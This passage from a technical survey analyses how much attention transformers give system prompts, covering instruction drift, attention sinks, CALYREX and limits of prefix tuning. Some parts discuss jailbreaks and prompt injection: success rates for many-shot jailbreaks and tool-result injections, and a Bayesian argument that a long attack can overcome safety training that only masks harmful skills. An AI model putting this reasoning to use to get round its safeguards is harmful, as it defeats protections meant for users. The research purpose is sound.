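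Suppose the system prompt has 50 tokens, the user's text 450 and the model's output 500. If $\mu_g$ is the same for all three, their weights are 5%, 45% and 50%. If the user had also pasted in a 9,000-token document, the weights would be 0.5%, 94.5% and 5%.

The ratio between two groups' weights is $Z_g/Z_k$, which doesn't depend on any third group. So for a given query, a long answer from the model reduces the weights on the system prompt and the user's text by the same factor. More text from the user changes the ratio between them.

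Ordinary softmax attention reserves no share of the weight for instructions. A developer's rule, a user's question and a retrieved web page all enter the same sum, which distinguishes them only by their lengths and scores. Training can teach a model to give system prompts higher scores, but this raises $\delta$ without guaranteeing a minimum $\lambda$. The prompt's weight $\lambda$ also cannot be exactly 1 while content is present, because a content token always attends at least to itself. An instruction such as "ignore everything in the document" can therefore bring the document's weight in a head close to zero, but not to exactly zero.

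### Instruction drift in 2024

Many chatbot users have seen a model follow its system prompt at first and then gradually stop. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) and proposed falling attention to the prompt as a cause.

In the experiment, two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. To test one copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other's latest message with a probe question and used a short program to score the reply from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. The researchers wrote 100 such prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember.

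In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt and began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could know only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues recorded the share of attention on the system prompt during 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B. In the head they plot, the 11th in layer 24, the share fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost flat while the model wrote an answer. If $\delta$ had been constant, the share would have fallen smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. The plateaus mean $\delta$ rose during each answer about as fast as the length term fell. This happens if the model's own tokens add little to $Z_C$ and the other speaker's tokens add a lot.

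Their explanation is geometric. They prove that, in a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks, tokens generated from a prompt stay within a narrow cone of directions around the prompt's vectors, as long as the attention matrices keep vectors inside that cone. Text from another speaker widens the cone. The theorem is about the directions of hidden states and doesn't give attention weights, so it makes the plateaus plausible but doesn't derive them.

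The evidence that falling attention causes the drift is fairly weak. The drift scores come from a 70-billion-parameter model, while the plotted attention comes from one head of a 7-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed falling attention and drift occurring together. They also found that training on human feedback had increased LLaMA2-7B's attention to system prompts, but that attention still declined.

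Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share to a power $k$ between 0 and 1 in every head and rescales the remaining weights to fit:

$$\lambda' = \lambda^{k}$$

With $k = 0.8$, a weight of 5% becomes 9.1%, and a weight of 0.9% becomes about 2.3%. The relative weights among the prompt tokens, and among the content tokens, stay the same. The method needs no training, but it reduces accuracy. In tests that inserted exam questions from the MMLU benchmark partway through a conversation, stronger settings improved adherence but lowered the exam score.

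Two simpler methods had the same trade-off. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well as either on average, though repetition did better late in the conversation and split-softmax did better early on. The logistic form suggests this is because repetition increases $m$ as $n$ grows, while $\lambda^k$ still goes to zero whenever $\lambda$ does.

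### Long conversations with newer models

More recent models still lose track of instructions, over conversations several times as long. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) built 50-turn conversations from simulated users' questions and 1,446 constraints extracted from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. It tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and ten open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120B, but not the largest commercial models. It used gpt-oss-120B to judge every answer, including that model's own.

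When the user stated one constraint in the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first and last turns. With three constraints stated together it fell by 38%, and when the user added them one at a time it fell by 63%. Gemini, the best of the models, lost up to 12% with a single constraint, 25% with three at once and 40% with three added one at a time. Truncation may explain some of the decline. The test used a sliding window for conversations that outgrew a model's context, which could have cut off the turn containing the constraint.

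In a variant of the test, the user replaced the constraint with a new one every ten turns, and accuracy returned each time to about its first-turn level. The conversation was by then up to 40 turns long, so with a constant $\delta$ the new constraint would have started with a very small weight. Length alone therefore can't explain the failures. A recent instruction must have some advantage over an old one, whether because its scores are higher or because the model has not yet written answers that break it. Canaverde and colleagues also found that accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn.

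Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps accumulating. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B play customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight, and measured at each turn how far the models' word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1. The divergence fluctuated within a narrow band. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the divergence, and for the 8B model the estimated long-run level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. For some models, the drift resumed in later turns.

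These results conflict with SEQUOR's less than they seem to. Dongre and colleagues measured similarity to another model, which may not reflect whether an answer obeys an instruction, and their conversations ran for only about ten turns. Under the logistic form, if every turn adds the same amount of text, each turn also lowers $\ln(m/n)$ by less than the one before. The second turn lowers it by 0.69 and the tenth by only 0.11. A curve that looks level around turn ten can still fall a good deal by turn 50.

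Other work mostly finds some decline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study that found compliance falling with conversation length across several model architectures. In a small test of 32 conversations, Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. The French share of its replies fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% in the next seven, and 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout. None of these behavioural tests also measured $\lambda$, so they don't show whether it predicts behaviour.

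### Attention sinks

A large $\lambda$ can also overstate the prompt's effect, because much of that weight may fall on a token that contributes almost nothing to the output. In most trained models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of the sequence, whatever it is, and researchers call this token an attention sink. One common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to add for some token. If it goes to a token with a small value vector, it adds little to the output.

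Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, counted the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 30%, using 64-token passages from Wikipedia. With the usual start token in place, 93% of heads in Llama-2-7B passed this threshold, as did 99% in Llama-3.2-3B and 98% in Mistral-7B. Without a start token, the first ordinary word drew this attention instead in most of the models they tried, with 93% of heads passing the threshold in Llama-2-7B, 92% in Llama-3.2-3B, 82% in Qwen2-7B and 73% in Pythia-1B. The effect nearly vanished only in Mistral-7B, at 3%. Such short passages make the threshold easier to reach, since each token has fewer others to attend to.

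They trace the effect to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. To test this, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself as well. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from nearly zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B. Changing the rotary position assigned to the first token's key had little effect on the Llama and Qwen models.

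Suppose a start token takes 60% of a head's attention, a 50-token instruction takes 4% and the content takes 36%. If the start token counts as part of the prompt, $\lambda$ is 64%. If it is left out of both groups, the instruction's share is 4/40, or 10%. Giving the start token its own group, as in the previous section, avoids overstating the instruction's weight.

That remedy fails when the instruction itself begins the sequence, as it can in Qwen2 or Pythia. Its first word then becomes the sink. Without the instruction, the first word of the content would have been the sink, so part of the large $\lambda$ reflects only the change from one sink to another. Xiang found that punctuation inside a prompt can also act as a sink. After training, the punctuation and the first token dominated Pythia-160m's attention to the prompt, though they carried no information specific to that prompt.

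### Designs that change the sum

Some models remove the need for a sink token by changing the softmax. In gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, each head has a learned number $b$ whose exponential joins the denominator but has no value vector:

$$h_i = \frac{Z_P\,h_p + Z_C\,h_c}{Z_P + Z_C + e^{b}}$$

The weights on actual tokens now sum to less than one, so a head can output nearly zero without attending to any particular token. The ratio of the prompt's weight to the content's is still $Z_P/Z_C$. In the earlier example, a sink term as large as the other two sums combined would halve the output from $(0.39, 1.30)$ to $(0.19, 0.65)$, while the prompt kept 69% of the attention on tokens. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next as another recent design that reduces sinks. It multiplies each head's output by a learned gate, which scales the prompt's shift by the same factor.

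Sliding-window layers can reduce $\lambda$ to exactly zero. In these layers a token can attend only to the most recent tokens, say the last 1,024, which saves memory and time. With $\delta = 0$, a 50-token prompt has a weight of 4.9% when it and the content just fill the window. Its tokens then drop out one by one, and after another 50 tokens of content its weight is zero. After that, the prompt can affect such a layer only through hidden states that already carry its influence. Xiang notes that the dilution bound does not cover these layers, because the number of visible tokens stops growing.

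The treatment of distance and length matters as well. ALiBi, a way of representing positions, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. A penalty of 0.01 per token lowers a score by 10 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, which divides its exponential by about 22,000, so a distant prompt loses weight much faster than its share of the tokens does. Scalable-Softmax has the opposite tendency. It multiplies all scores by $s\ln N$, where $N$ is the length of the context and $s$ a learned number. If every prompt token scores $d$ higher than every content token before this scaling, then for a long text the input to the logistic function is approximately

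$$\ln m + (s\,d - 1)\ln n$$

and $\lambda$ no longer falls with length once $s\,d$ reaches 1. The scaling also magnifies any advantage that the content has, so it helps an instruction only in heads that already favour it.

### A separate pathway for the system prompt

All of these designs leave the system prompt and the content in a single sum. *CALYREX* (Li, 2026) instead gives the system prompt its own softmax. It adds attention blocks between a model's existing layers. In these blocks, every later token computes a query as usual, but the keys and values come only from the system prompt, so $\lambda = 1$ however long the conversation gets. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, and then a small feed-forward network adds its own. The original layers are unchanged, and $\lambda$ still falls in them.

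Reserving a channel for the system prompt doesn't guarantee how much influence the prompt has. Inside an added block, the user's text cannot take attention away from the system prompt, but it still affects the queries, which determine which parts of the prompt each token attends to. Later layers can also counteract what the block adds.

Li tried the blocks at various depths of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Five blocks in the last eighth of the layers gave the best overall results, while blocks in early layers made attacks more successful. The main test used the same placement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li trained only the new blocks, which have about 1.3 billion weights, on 50,000 examples. For comparison, Li added ordinary adapters of the same total size at the same depth to a second copy of the model and trained them on the same data.

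| Test (all figures in %) | Unmodified model | Adapter | CALYREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: follows checkable instructions | 71.2 | 61.7 | 69.1 |
| The same, with long text added | 41.4 | 31.8 | 33.9 |
| SysBench: follows system prompt over several turns | 60.8 | 42.3 | 58.6 |
| Successful many-shot jailbreaks | 10.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| Successful injections through tool results | 82.0 | 71.6 | 81.9 |

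The design scored 7.4 points higher than the adapter on IFEval and 16.3 points higher on SysBench. It also had a 13-point lower success rate for many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On all three, the unmodified model did better than both trained versions, a loss Li attributes to the training data. The adapter is the right comparison for isolating the effect of the pathway, but these results don't show that adding the pathway to an existing model makes it follow its system prompt better.

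The test with long added text most closely matches the dilution problem, and CALYREX beat the adapter there by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. CALYREX did clearly worse than the adapter against instructions hidden in tool results. Each version was trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gaps. The extra blocks also slow the model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, reading a prompt took 18% to 20% longer and generating text took 12% to 13% longer.

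## The view that a prompt can only select abilities the model already has

Even a head that gives the prompt nearly all of its attention returns little more than an average of the prompt tokens' value vectors. Petrov and colleagues conclude from this restriction that prompts, soft prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model acquired in training, but do not teach it new ones.

Petrov and colleagues softened this conclusion between versions of their paper. The first version, from October 2023, stated that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In the version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they changed "cannot" to "may not be able to". They also called the methods "potentially" rather than "strictly" less expressive than retraining all the weights. The derivation for a single layer stayed the same, so the doubt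 is about how much follows from it.

### The directions open to a prefix

A prefix with one trained vector $s$ has the same prompt output, $W_V s$, for every token of every text. The text affects $\lambda$, and so how strongly the prefix acts, but not the direction of the vector the prefix adds. Petrov and colleagues checked this on a head in the first layer of LLaMA. They scaled down the head's unprompted output, added the fixed vector, and got the head's output with the prefix.

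The part that a prefix of $n$ vectors adds to a head's attention output lies in a space of at most $n$ dimensions. In GPT-2, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, so a five-vector prefix can reach at most 5 of the 64 dimensions in each head.

Trained prefixes may use even fewer. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix that made GPT-2 label texts by emotion, then measured how the last input token divided its attention among the ten positions. In the first layer the division was almost the same for every text, so the ten vectors acted like a single fixed one. The division varied more in some other layers, including the third, where the shares of three positions varied widely.

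Their suggested explanation is that each vector $s$ must both attract attention through its key $W_K s$ and push the output in a useful direction through its value $W_V s$, and a vector that does one well may do the other poorly. This would not apply to Li and Liang's original prefixes, whose keys and values can be chosen independently. *Prefix-Tuning+* (2025) attributes the weak results of prefixes on recent large models to a different trade-off, in which a prefix can gain influence within a head only by reducing the input's influence.

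The limit on dimensions is tight only for short prefixes. It applies to each head separately, and every head has its own $\lambda$, so in a layer with 16 heads, a single prefix vector can shift the block's output within a space of up to 16 dimensions. Once a prompt has 64 tokens with independent values, it can span all the dimensions of a 64-entry head. For an instruction of a few hundred words, the only restriction that still matters is that, within a layer, the prompt can't change a head's relative attention to the content tokens for given hidden states.

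### Experiments with sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues tested what this means for learning by training small transformers on number puzzles and then trying to adapt them. They counted an answer as correct only if every number in it was right.

| Layers and heads | Trained on | Adapted to | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
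| 1 layer, 4 heads | Four tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High (all weights) |
| 40 layers, 4 heads each | Four tasks | Sorting upwards, then adding 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| 40 layers, 4 heads each | Four tasks | Double histogram | 1% | Not reported |
| 4 layers, 4 heads each | Four tasks | Double histogram | 0% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |

The first model was trained on lists of ten digits between 0 and 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order, and reached 91% accuracy. Its single attention head learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest first, but a prefix scales all of these attention weights by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Retraining all the model's weights did reverse the order of attention, but the model then scored 0% at sorting in ascending order.

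The second model learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every number, and adding 2 to every number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so the model solved each on about a quarter of attempts. With a single prefix vector trained for one task, it solved that task at least 90% of the time and almost never performed the others.

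The 40-layer model could also combine two of its tasks. With a longer prefix, it sorted a list in ascending order and added 1 to each number, a combination it had never done in training. The same method failed on the double histogram, which replaces each number with the number of times it occurs in the list, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. Two transformer layers with two heads are enough to compute the double histogram exactly, so the task isn't inherently hard for a transformer.

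A shortage of trainable numbers doesn't explain the failure either. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small trained correction to a weight matrix. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, to the feed-forward blocks of a four-layer model. This trained exactly as many numbers as a 12-vector prefix, but the model reached 92% accuracy on the double histogram task with LoRA and 0% with the prefix.

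This comparison is the best evidence that prefixes are an inefficient way to learn new tasks, but it also weakens the proposed explanation. The LoRA corrections did not change any query or key matrix. If the double histogram required new attention patterns, LoRA must have produced them indirectly, by changing the hidden states that entered later layers. A prefix can also change later layers' inputs, so the restriction within a layer cannot by itself explain the difference.

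The downward-sorting result has a clearer cause, because a one-layer model has no later attention block to make up for the restriction. In deeper models, a score near zero shows only that training did not find a working prefix, and one may still exist.

### How a fixed shift can select a task

Adding the same vector to every input can turn a model that sorts into one that adds. Petrov and colleagues propose that this happens because the attention block works on all four tasks at once and writes the results into different parts of the residual stream. They suggest that another part indicates which result the feed-forward block should use, and that the prefix changes this part.

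A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose attention has written the smallest number in the list into one entry of the hidden state, $a$, and the largest into another, $b$. A third entry, $z$, acts as a switch, and the feed-forward block computes

$$\max(0,\; a - 10z) + \max\big(0,\; b - 10(1-z)\big)$$

For a list whose smallest number is 2 and largest is 6, the result is 2 when $z = 0$ and 6 when $z = 1$. A prefix that adds 1 to $z$ therefore makes the model start its answer with the largest number instead of the smallest. The same shift works for any list of digits from 0 to 7 and does not change the head's relative attention to the numbers. But if the model had never learned to find the largest number, $b$ would hold nothing useful, and adding 1 to $z$ would not help.

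The four-task model's activations support this account. At the last input position, where the model must select a task, the unprompted model's attention output was unrelated to the task it then performed. When prefixes were added, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each one.

In principle, a prefix could do more than select abilities the model already has. Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer in which one soft-prompt vector can specify any mapping from a single input token to a single output token. The vector is a lookup table with one entry for each possible input, and the hand-set weights read out the right entry. With a vocabulary of ten tokens there are ten billion such mappings, and a one-token text prompt could pick out at most ten of them. They argue that trained models don't work this way, so the limits they found depend on the weights that training produces.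 Universality theorems, which construct transformers that a prompt can steer to almost any function, also rely on specially chosen weights. But for a given single layer, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs datasets that no prompt of any length can make the layer memorise.

Written prompts face an additional limit because there are finitely many of a given length. With ten possible tokens, there are 100,000 five-token prompts but a million ways to assign one-token answers to six questions. These prompts therefore can't make a model that always gives its most likely answer produce every assignment, whatever its weights. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a limit of this general kind for prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answers' length. For some sets of questions,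 changing such a prompt can't make any transformer with fixed weights produce every possible set of answers.

They also prove two results about length. If a model can't solve a task with long answers unaided, then with high probability a prompt much shorter than the answers won't enable it to. They attribute this to the prompt's limited effect on the later part of the output, which fits with the fall in $\lambda$ as text accumulates. A prompt much longer than the task tends to make the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token, as expected if $\lambda$ is close to 1. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the answers avoid both problems. These results show that text prompts have limits, but they don't show that prompts only work for tasks the model learned in training.

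### Prompting as Bayesian conditioning

Another argument for selection doesn't rely on attention. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as practice on many tasks. Each training text comes from a task $\tau$ that the model isn't given, and training rewards accurate next-token predictions. The best possible predictor under these conditions assigns a probability to every task, updates those probabilities with each token, and uses them as weights to average the tasks' predictions.

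A prompt $s$ is then simply evidence about the task. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\tau \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(s \mid \tau')\,P(\tau')}$$

The prior $P(\tau)$ is the task's share of the training data. If it is zero, the predictor gives the task zero probability whatever the prompt. Otherwise, some long enough prompt will make the predictor almost certain of that task.

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on coin tosses, for which the ideal predictor is easy to calculate. They trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on sequences from coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

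Six written tosses are too few to hold the prediction at 20%. One head in six gives a prediction of 25%, and no heads gives 12.5%. Even if a prompt gave exactly 20%, as three tails does, it would contain so little evidence that the next few tosses would shift the prediction too far. The researchers tried every sequence of six tosses and none was optimal, but a soft prompt of six trained vectors was.

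No prefix worked for the second target. This source picks one of two coins at random, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%, and then keeps tossing it. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction for another head is very nearly 80%, because the coin is almost certainly the second one. The original predictor would give 92%. Correct predictions require putting all the probability on two biases, 20% and 80%, but the original predictor starts from a flat prior, which coin tosses can only turn into a distribution with a single peak. A soft prompt of 25 vectors also failed, whereas LoRA and full retraining both succeeded in the transformer.

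This limit differs from the one that Petrov and colleagues describe. The model's training had included both coins, and a long enough prompt could select either, but a prompt couldn't keep both possible while ruling out the coins in between.

Genewein and colleagues argue that no prompt makes the ideal predictor optimal on a "substantially" novel task, one that requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. A coin with a new bias doesn't count as substantially novel. They concede that it may be hard to say which tasks do count for a large language model.

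Two of their other results make the boundary still less clear. In the first, six soft-prompt vectors made an untrained transformer with random weights predict both the random coins and the two-coin source nearly as well as the ideal predictor, at least for the 50 tosses on which they had tuned the prompt. Soft prompts can therefore create simple behaviour that the model did not learn in training. The second result is theoretical. A predictor whose prior covers every computable source of data can come arbitrarily close to any computable target, given a suitable and possibly enormous prompt. Such a predictor already covers every computable task, so the claim that prompts only select existing abilities would not rule out any of those tasks.

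### Translating a language the model has never seen

Petrov and colleagues made one testable prediction about large models. They expected in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in its prompt, to fail at translating into a language the model had never seen, even with many translation pairs in the prompt.

One test of this view uses Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book, which supplies a grammar of the language, a bilingual word list and 375 sentence pairs. A model reads some or all of this in its prompt and then translates new sentences. The usual score, ChrF, measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

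*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that the benchmark's creators reached 45.8 translating from English into Kalamang. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context could hold the entire grammar, later scored 59.1, higher than the human score.

Could models have learned Kalamang from their training data in the meantime? Concern about such leaks is one reason why *SIEVE* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, prints none of its example questions. But current models still seem to know very little of the language. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored only 12.03 without help, the highest of the models tried. Sections of the grammar book in the prompt gave 27.76, better than any method in the study that changed weights, the best of which scored 21.48. (These figures are for ChrF++, a variant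 that also counts matching words, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

The prediction was therefore wrong for Kalamang. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) later separated the book's explanations from its example sentences, such as "ma sontum leng-et=at merengguen", which the grammar translates as "He gathered the village people". Almost all of the improvement came from the examples, and a small translation model fine-tuned on the same kind of sentence pairs did about as well. This is evidence against the idea that the models had studied the grammar as a linguist would. The prediction still fails, though, because Petrov and colleagues had expected sentence pairs to be insufficient.

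Their theory could explain the result as another combination of known skills. A model that can find a word in a list, copy its counterpart and imitate the order of an example sentence might translate Kalamang without any new ability. This is plausible, and it fits the weighted average. When the model translates "village", a head's query can match that word's entry in the prompt and retrieve its value, and the query for the next word can match a different entry. The prompt output therefore changes from token to token, and the prompt works as a store of information, which is much more than a push in a fixed direction.

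However, if this defence counts "learning to translate from examples" as an ability that a prompt can select, the view no longer predicts that a model will fail at any particular new language. Making such a prediction would first require an independent list of the model's abilities.

Success with Kalamang also doesn't carry over to every language. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, adding grammar-book material to the prompt gave worse results than no help for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect from Switzerland, and Mandan, a Native American language. The study suggests that such material helps most when a model has no prior knowledge of the language. That might explain the result for Tuatschin, but it hardly explains the result for Mandan, which the study describes as absent from the training data.

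Models may be uneven at using reference material, and training can target that skill. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) builds prompts from up to 100 dictionary entries, example translations and a grammar passage, and uses reinforcement learning to train a model to translate better with them. This training changes the weights, so any gain would come from a better ability to learn from prompts, not from the prompts alone.

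### Can a prompt create new harmful behaviour?

In the 2023 version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues concluded from their theory that prompts and prefixes cannot steer a model towards new adversarial behaviours. If so, when an attacker's prompt gets a safety-trained model to misbehave, the training must have masked the undesirable skill without removing it. In the published version, they say only that prompts "might be unable" to produce new behaviour of this kind.

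The inference about masking is sound in many cases, even without the theory of attention. If an attacker adds a string of gibberish to a request and the model replies with accurate instructions for something dangerous, the model must already have had the knowledge, because the gibberish couldn't have supplied it.

The Bayesian account suggests why masking would be fragile. Suppose safety training has cut the odds of a harmful mode of behaviour to one in a million, and every token of an attack is twice as likely under that mode as under normal behaviour. After 20 tokens the odds have risen by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the two modes are about equally likely. A long enough attack of this kind would overcome any prior above zero, and lowering a probability in training doesn't make it zero. Real models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so the numbers are only an illustration.

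Some of the evidence above conflicts with the broader claim that prompts cannot produce harmful behaviour that is new to the model. The 40-layer model had never sorted a list and then added 1 to it, but a prefix made it do so 93% of the time. A harmful task can likewise combine steps that are each harmless. For example, a model that can imitate a person's writing style and summarise their public posts has the abilities needed to write a convincing fraudulent message to that person's colleagues, even if its training data contained no such message.

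A prompt can also supply information that the weights lack. The Kalamang models used words that could only have come from the prompt, and an attacker could likewise paste in a technical document. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights would therefore protect against people who don't have that knowledge, but much less against those who have the material and want help applying it.

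## The view that depth lets a prompt do far more

A prompt leaves a head's relative attention to the content tokens unchanged only if their hidden states stay the same, and from the second layer on, the prompt has already changed those states. On this view, the changes build up with depth until a prompt can produce behaviour that no single layer could.

### Two layers worked out

Petrov and colleagues worked through the smallest case, a prefix with one trained vector $s$ in front of two attention layers. They leave out the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, so the second layer's input is simply the first layer's output. Write $c_i$ for token $i$'s content output in the first layer, $\lambda_i$ for its mixing weight there, and $\mu = W_V s$ for the prefix's value. Token $i$ then enters the second layer as

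$$x_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,c_i + \lambda_i\,\mu$$

The second layer scores token $j$ for token $i$ as $x_i^{\top} G\, x_j$, where $G = W_Q^{\top} W_K/\sqrt{d_k}$ combines that layer's query and key matrices. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\begin{aligned} s_{ij} = {} & \lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^{\top}G\,\mu + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,c_i^{\top}G\,\mu \\ & + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^{\top}G\,c_j + (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,c_i^{\top}G\,c_j \end{aligned}$$

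The product $\mu^{\top}G\,\mu$ is the same for every pair of tokens, $c_i^{\top}G\,\mu$ depends on the query token, and $\mu^{\top}G\,c_j$ depends on the key token. The last product, $c_i^{\top}G\,c_j$, is the score the pair would have without the prefix, here scaled down by the factors in front of it.

If every token has the same mixing weight $\lambda$, the constant and the query term add the same amount to the scores of all content tokens, so they don't affect the relative attention. The gap between two content tokens $j$ and $k$ becomes

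$$s_{ij}-s_{ik} = (1-\lambda)^2\,c_i^{\top}G\,(c_j-c_k) + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,\mu^{\top}G\,(c_j-c_k)$$

The prefix shrinks the original gap and gives each token a bonus that depends on how well its key matches $\mu$.

For example, let $G$ be the identity matrix, so a score is a dot product. A query token with $c = (1, 0)$ can attend to token A, with $c = (2, 0)$, and token B, with $c = (1, 4)$. Without the prefix, the scores are 2 and 1, and A receives 73% of the attention the two share. A prefix with $\mu = (0, 1)$ and a mixing weight of 0.5 for all three tokens changes their vectors to $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2.5)$. The scores become 0.75 and 1.5, and B receives 68% of the shared attention. The prefix has reversed which token receives more attention in the second layer without changing the relative attention in the first.

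But it has only shrunk $c_i^{\top}G\,c_j$, the part of the score in which the two content tokens interact. Retraining can replace $G$ with $G + \Delta G$, which adds a new interaction, $c_i^{\top}\Delta G\,c_j$. Suppose "bank" scores "river" above "money" by 1, and "loan" scores "money" above "river" by 1. Retraining could swap both preferences. With equal mixing weights, a prefix cannot, because it gives "river" the same bonus for both queries, and the two swaps need opposite changes.

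This limit is less strict than it looks, because the second term depends on the key token as well as the query token. Petrov and colleagues describe it as depending only on the query token, but it contains $\lambda_j$, the key token's mixing weight. If "river" took in more of the prefix than "money" did, the term can raise the score of "river" for one query and lower it for another, which makes the double swap possible. A longer prompt loosens the limit further, because the prompt output then differs from token to token and $\mu$ is no longer a single vector.

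Petrov and colleagues nevertheless expected deep models to gain little from this, because in each layer a trained prefix vector interacts with each content token only through a single score, and information passes between content tokens through fixed weights. As an extreme case, they note that if all information has to pass through a feed-forward block with a zero weight matrix, no prefix can recover it.

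### The feed-forward block

Between attention blocks, the shifted hidden state passes through a feed-forward block. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a prompt's effect at this point is exactly equivalent to a change in the feed-forward block's weights.

The algebra is short. Let $a$ be the vector that the feed-forward block would receive for one token without the prompt, $\Delta$ the change the prompt makes to it, and $W$ the block's first weight matrix. With the prompt, the block starts by computing $W(a + \Delta)$. The same result comes from feeding in the old vector $a$ and adding to $W$ the matrix

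$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\Delta)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}, \qquad\text{since}\qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\Delta$$

Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $a^{\top}$, so the matrix has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries $\Delta$ past the feed-forward block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) handles this by changing the block's last-layer biases as well as its first weight matrix.

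$\Delta$ comes from the weighted average. In the first layer, $\Delta$ is the total shift from all the heads, so a token that gives the prompt almost no attention gets almost no weight change. In later layers, $\Delta$ also includes any shift the token carries over from earlier layers.

The weight change $\Delta W$ depends on the token, so prompting is not a form of fine-tuning, which makes one change that all tokens and texts share. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (2, 0)$ and $\Delta = (0, 1)$. Then $\Delta W$ has a single non-zero entry, 0.5 in the lower left, and adding it to $W$ turns $(2, 0)$ into $(2, 1)$ as required. The same $\Delta W$ has no effect on another token with $a = (0, 2)$, even if the prompt shifts that token by $(0, 1)$ too. A prompt therefore amounts to a separate weight change for every token, and attention determines what each change can be.

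This also explains why low rank is not what limits a prompt. The rank-one LoRA correction that taught a small model the double histogram, where a prefix had failed, had no higher rank than the implicit change a prompt makes. But training could choose both factors of the LoRA matrix freely, while a prompt's implicit change has one factor fixed at $a$ and the other limited to what the attention heads can produce.

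Dherin and colleagues suggest that the implicit update may help explain how models use examples in a prompt to pick up patterns they never saw in training. The equation is compatible with that explanation, but equally with selection, since it describes the same shift in different terms. The feed-forward block does add nonlinearity. A modest shift can turn some of its units on and others off, and the next attention layer then receives something quite different from the original hidden state plus a constant. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* leaves the size of these implicit updates in models trained on language to later work.

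### Theorems on what a prompt can do at best

Several groups have asked what a prompt could achieve if the transformer's weights were ideal for the purpose. They have mostly proved that there is a single transformer that can compute any function in some large class to within a chosen error, given the right prompt for that function. Mathematicians call such a transformer, steered by its prompt, a universal approximator.

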